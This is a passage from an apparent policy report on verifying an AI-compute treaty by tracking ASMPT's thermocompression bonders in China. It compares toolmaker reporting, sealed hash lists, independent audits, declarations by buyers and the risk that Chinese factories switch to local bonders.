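Rivals know more than the table might suggest. Engineers from several toolmakers often work in the same factory, and a salesperson who loses an order usually finds out who won it. *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도* (박, 2026) describes how Hanmi supports SK Hynix from offices in two cities where the memory maker has factories. Such staff would probably notice a new ASMPT machine. But a rival has a commercial motive to accuse ASMPT, and rivals' engineers in China face the same laws as ASMPT's. The treaty body should use such information to choose where to look, not as proof.

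Whistleblowers could help expose false entries. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and say they have strong precedents. An accounts clerk in Singapore who sees an invoice for a machine missing from the list would run much less risk by reporting it than an engineer in Suzhou would, unless the clerk has family on the mainland.

Without China in the treaty, the treaty body could not use site inspections, the most reliable check in the table. It could catch some false reports about imported machines but few false addresses. With China in the treaty, inspectors could visit, though they would have to guard against staged sites. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors of AI chips to check their hosts' identities against names submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering and test whether equipment works. Inspectors could do the same for bonders,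 for example by asking the factory to run a machine and watching it place a few dies.

### Keeping every tool record in Singapore

Storing every tool record in Singapore would keep requests away from the Shanghai staff and protect the records from a breakaway like the one at Nexperia. This is probably the cheapest remedy, and ASMPT could start before there is a treaty.

Apart from China's rules on important data, the database's main weakness is that it contains only what mainland engineers enter. If officials told them to stop recording visits to a certain factory, a machine there would appear to staff in Singapore to have needed no repairs.

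A single list of every TCB tool in the world would also attract spies, since it would show where the United States, Taiwan, Korea and China make their AI processors. ASMPT could store the addresses separately from the serial numbers, with different staff in charge of each, but that would slow down the company's own service teams as well as a thief.

### Reporting totals instead of names

ASMPT could report only the number of tools it delivered, for example 12 TCB tools to mainland customers in a quarter. Chinese officials would have less to object to, and customers would have less reason to feel betrayed. The treaty body could still estimate the maximum possible output. In the example above, knowing about the 40 extra machines matters a great deal, even without knowing where they are.

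But a total would not tell inspectors which factories to visit or reveal that a factory had moved a machine. It is also hard to check, because a false total looks like a true one. If only two or three Chinese factories were buying TCB tools, the total would nearly identify them, so ASMPT might still face retaliation.

A sealed list could fix part of this. ASMPT would add a long random number to each tool record, so that nobody could find a match by guessing serial numbers and addresses. It would then turn each record into a short code with a mathematical function that is practically impossible to reverse, and give the codes to the treaty body along with the totals. The codes would reveal nothing by themselves. If inspectors later visited a factory, ASMPT would disclose the records for that site, and the treaty body could recompute the codes to confirm that nobody had altered the records since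 filing.

Sealing a record proves that it has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. Sealing would also do little for a treaty without China, because there would be no inspections in which to open the records.

### Independent auditors

An outside auditor could read the full records in Singapore and tell the treaty body only whether they were accurate. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check the paperwork for a random sample of AI chip exports, as certifiers already do for sustainably produced commodities. They note that the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors, so a treaty body would first have to set standards and train auditors.

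Random sampling could take years to find a single false entry. If one of ASMPT's 40 entries were false and the auditor checked ten at random each year, the chance of finding it would be 25% in the first year and about 68% over four years. Checking all 40 would be better, and with so few machines it should not cost much.

Checking the list would not find a machine that ASMPT had left off it. The auditor should therefore start where ASMPT builds its TCB tools and account for every machine that leaves the production line, whether it is in a customer's factory, in stock or scrapped. The auditor could also compare the number of machines with ASMPT's purchases of parts that every bonder needs, such as heaters and cameras. An ordinary financial audit would not do this, because one machine is worth too little to matter in the accounts.

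The treaty body should choose and pay the auditor, since a firm that depends on ASMPT for its fees may not check carefully. Even a good auditor would have trouble in mainland China, where collecting supply-chain information for an outside body is legally risky. The audit could show that a machine left Singapore for Suzhou, but probably not that it is still in Suzhou.

Photographs and video calls could supply some of the missing information, though a factory could stage them or make them with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials ask chip owners, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip. A bonder is too big to mail to Singapore, but ASMPT could ask for a numbered part that it routinely exchanges, such as the head that holds the die. A factory that could not return the part would have to explain why. Returning it would show that the factory has the part, which is weaker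 evidence than seeing the whole machine.

### Making the buyer declare

A treaty could leave ASMPT out and require each factory to declare its own bonders, as chemical plants declare their own activities. One big advantage is that a factory knows about all its machines, including the locally made ones that no foreign maker can report. In the example of 100 bonders, honest buyers would declare all 100. ASMPT would also have nothing to fear from its customers.

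A factory that wants to cheat will leave machines off its declaration, and without ASMPT's list, inspectors would have nothing to compare the declaration with. The reporting duty would work only if China joined the treaty, since no other government could enforce it in Suzhou.

ASMPT could require a declaration in its sales contracts and refuse parts and repairs to any factory that did not file one. That would work for a while against a factory that depended on ASMPT's engineers. But it would anger customers about as much as direct reporting, and it could count as the kind of interference with Chinese companies that Beijing's 2026 decrees punish.

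Buyers' declarations would be more useful if they could be compared with ASMPT's reports. For machines made in China, they would have to be compared with Chinese toolmakers' reports, and a government that wanted to hide machines could alter both.

### If Chinese factories switch to local bonders

Reporting could also make China's bonders harder to count in the long run. Suppose the country with 100 machines buys 20 more each year. If it kept buying in the same proportions, foreign makers' reports would keep covering 60% of its machines. If the reporting duty drove it to buy only local machines, after three years the reports would cover only the original 60 of its 160 machines, or 37.5%.

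If every foreign maker had the same duty to report, a factory could avoid reports only by buying a Chinese machine and accepting its performance. If a Chinese bonder ran at half the speed of a foreign one, and 60% of its stacks worked instead of 80%, it would produce about 38% as many working stacks. China would then need 107 of its own machines to replace ASMPT's 40. These figures are assumptions, and the gap will shrink as Chinese makers gain experience.

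Chinese factories already have strong reasons to buy local machines, because American export controls could cut off foreign ones at any time. A reporting duty would therefore probably add much less pressure to buy local than a sales ban would. The pressure would be greater for a factory that was breaking the treaty, since it would gain the most from a machine that no foreign company knew about.

ASMPT's records could still give some warning of a switch. If a Suzhou packaging company stopped ordering TCB tools but kept buying wire bonders and parts from ASMPT, and its older TCB tools were already running at full capacity, it might have found another supplier. The treaty body could then ask the other foreign makers whether they had sold the company any TCB tools. If none had, it would have reason to suspect that the company was using Chinese ones, but it would not know how many.
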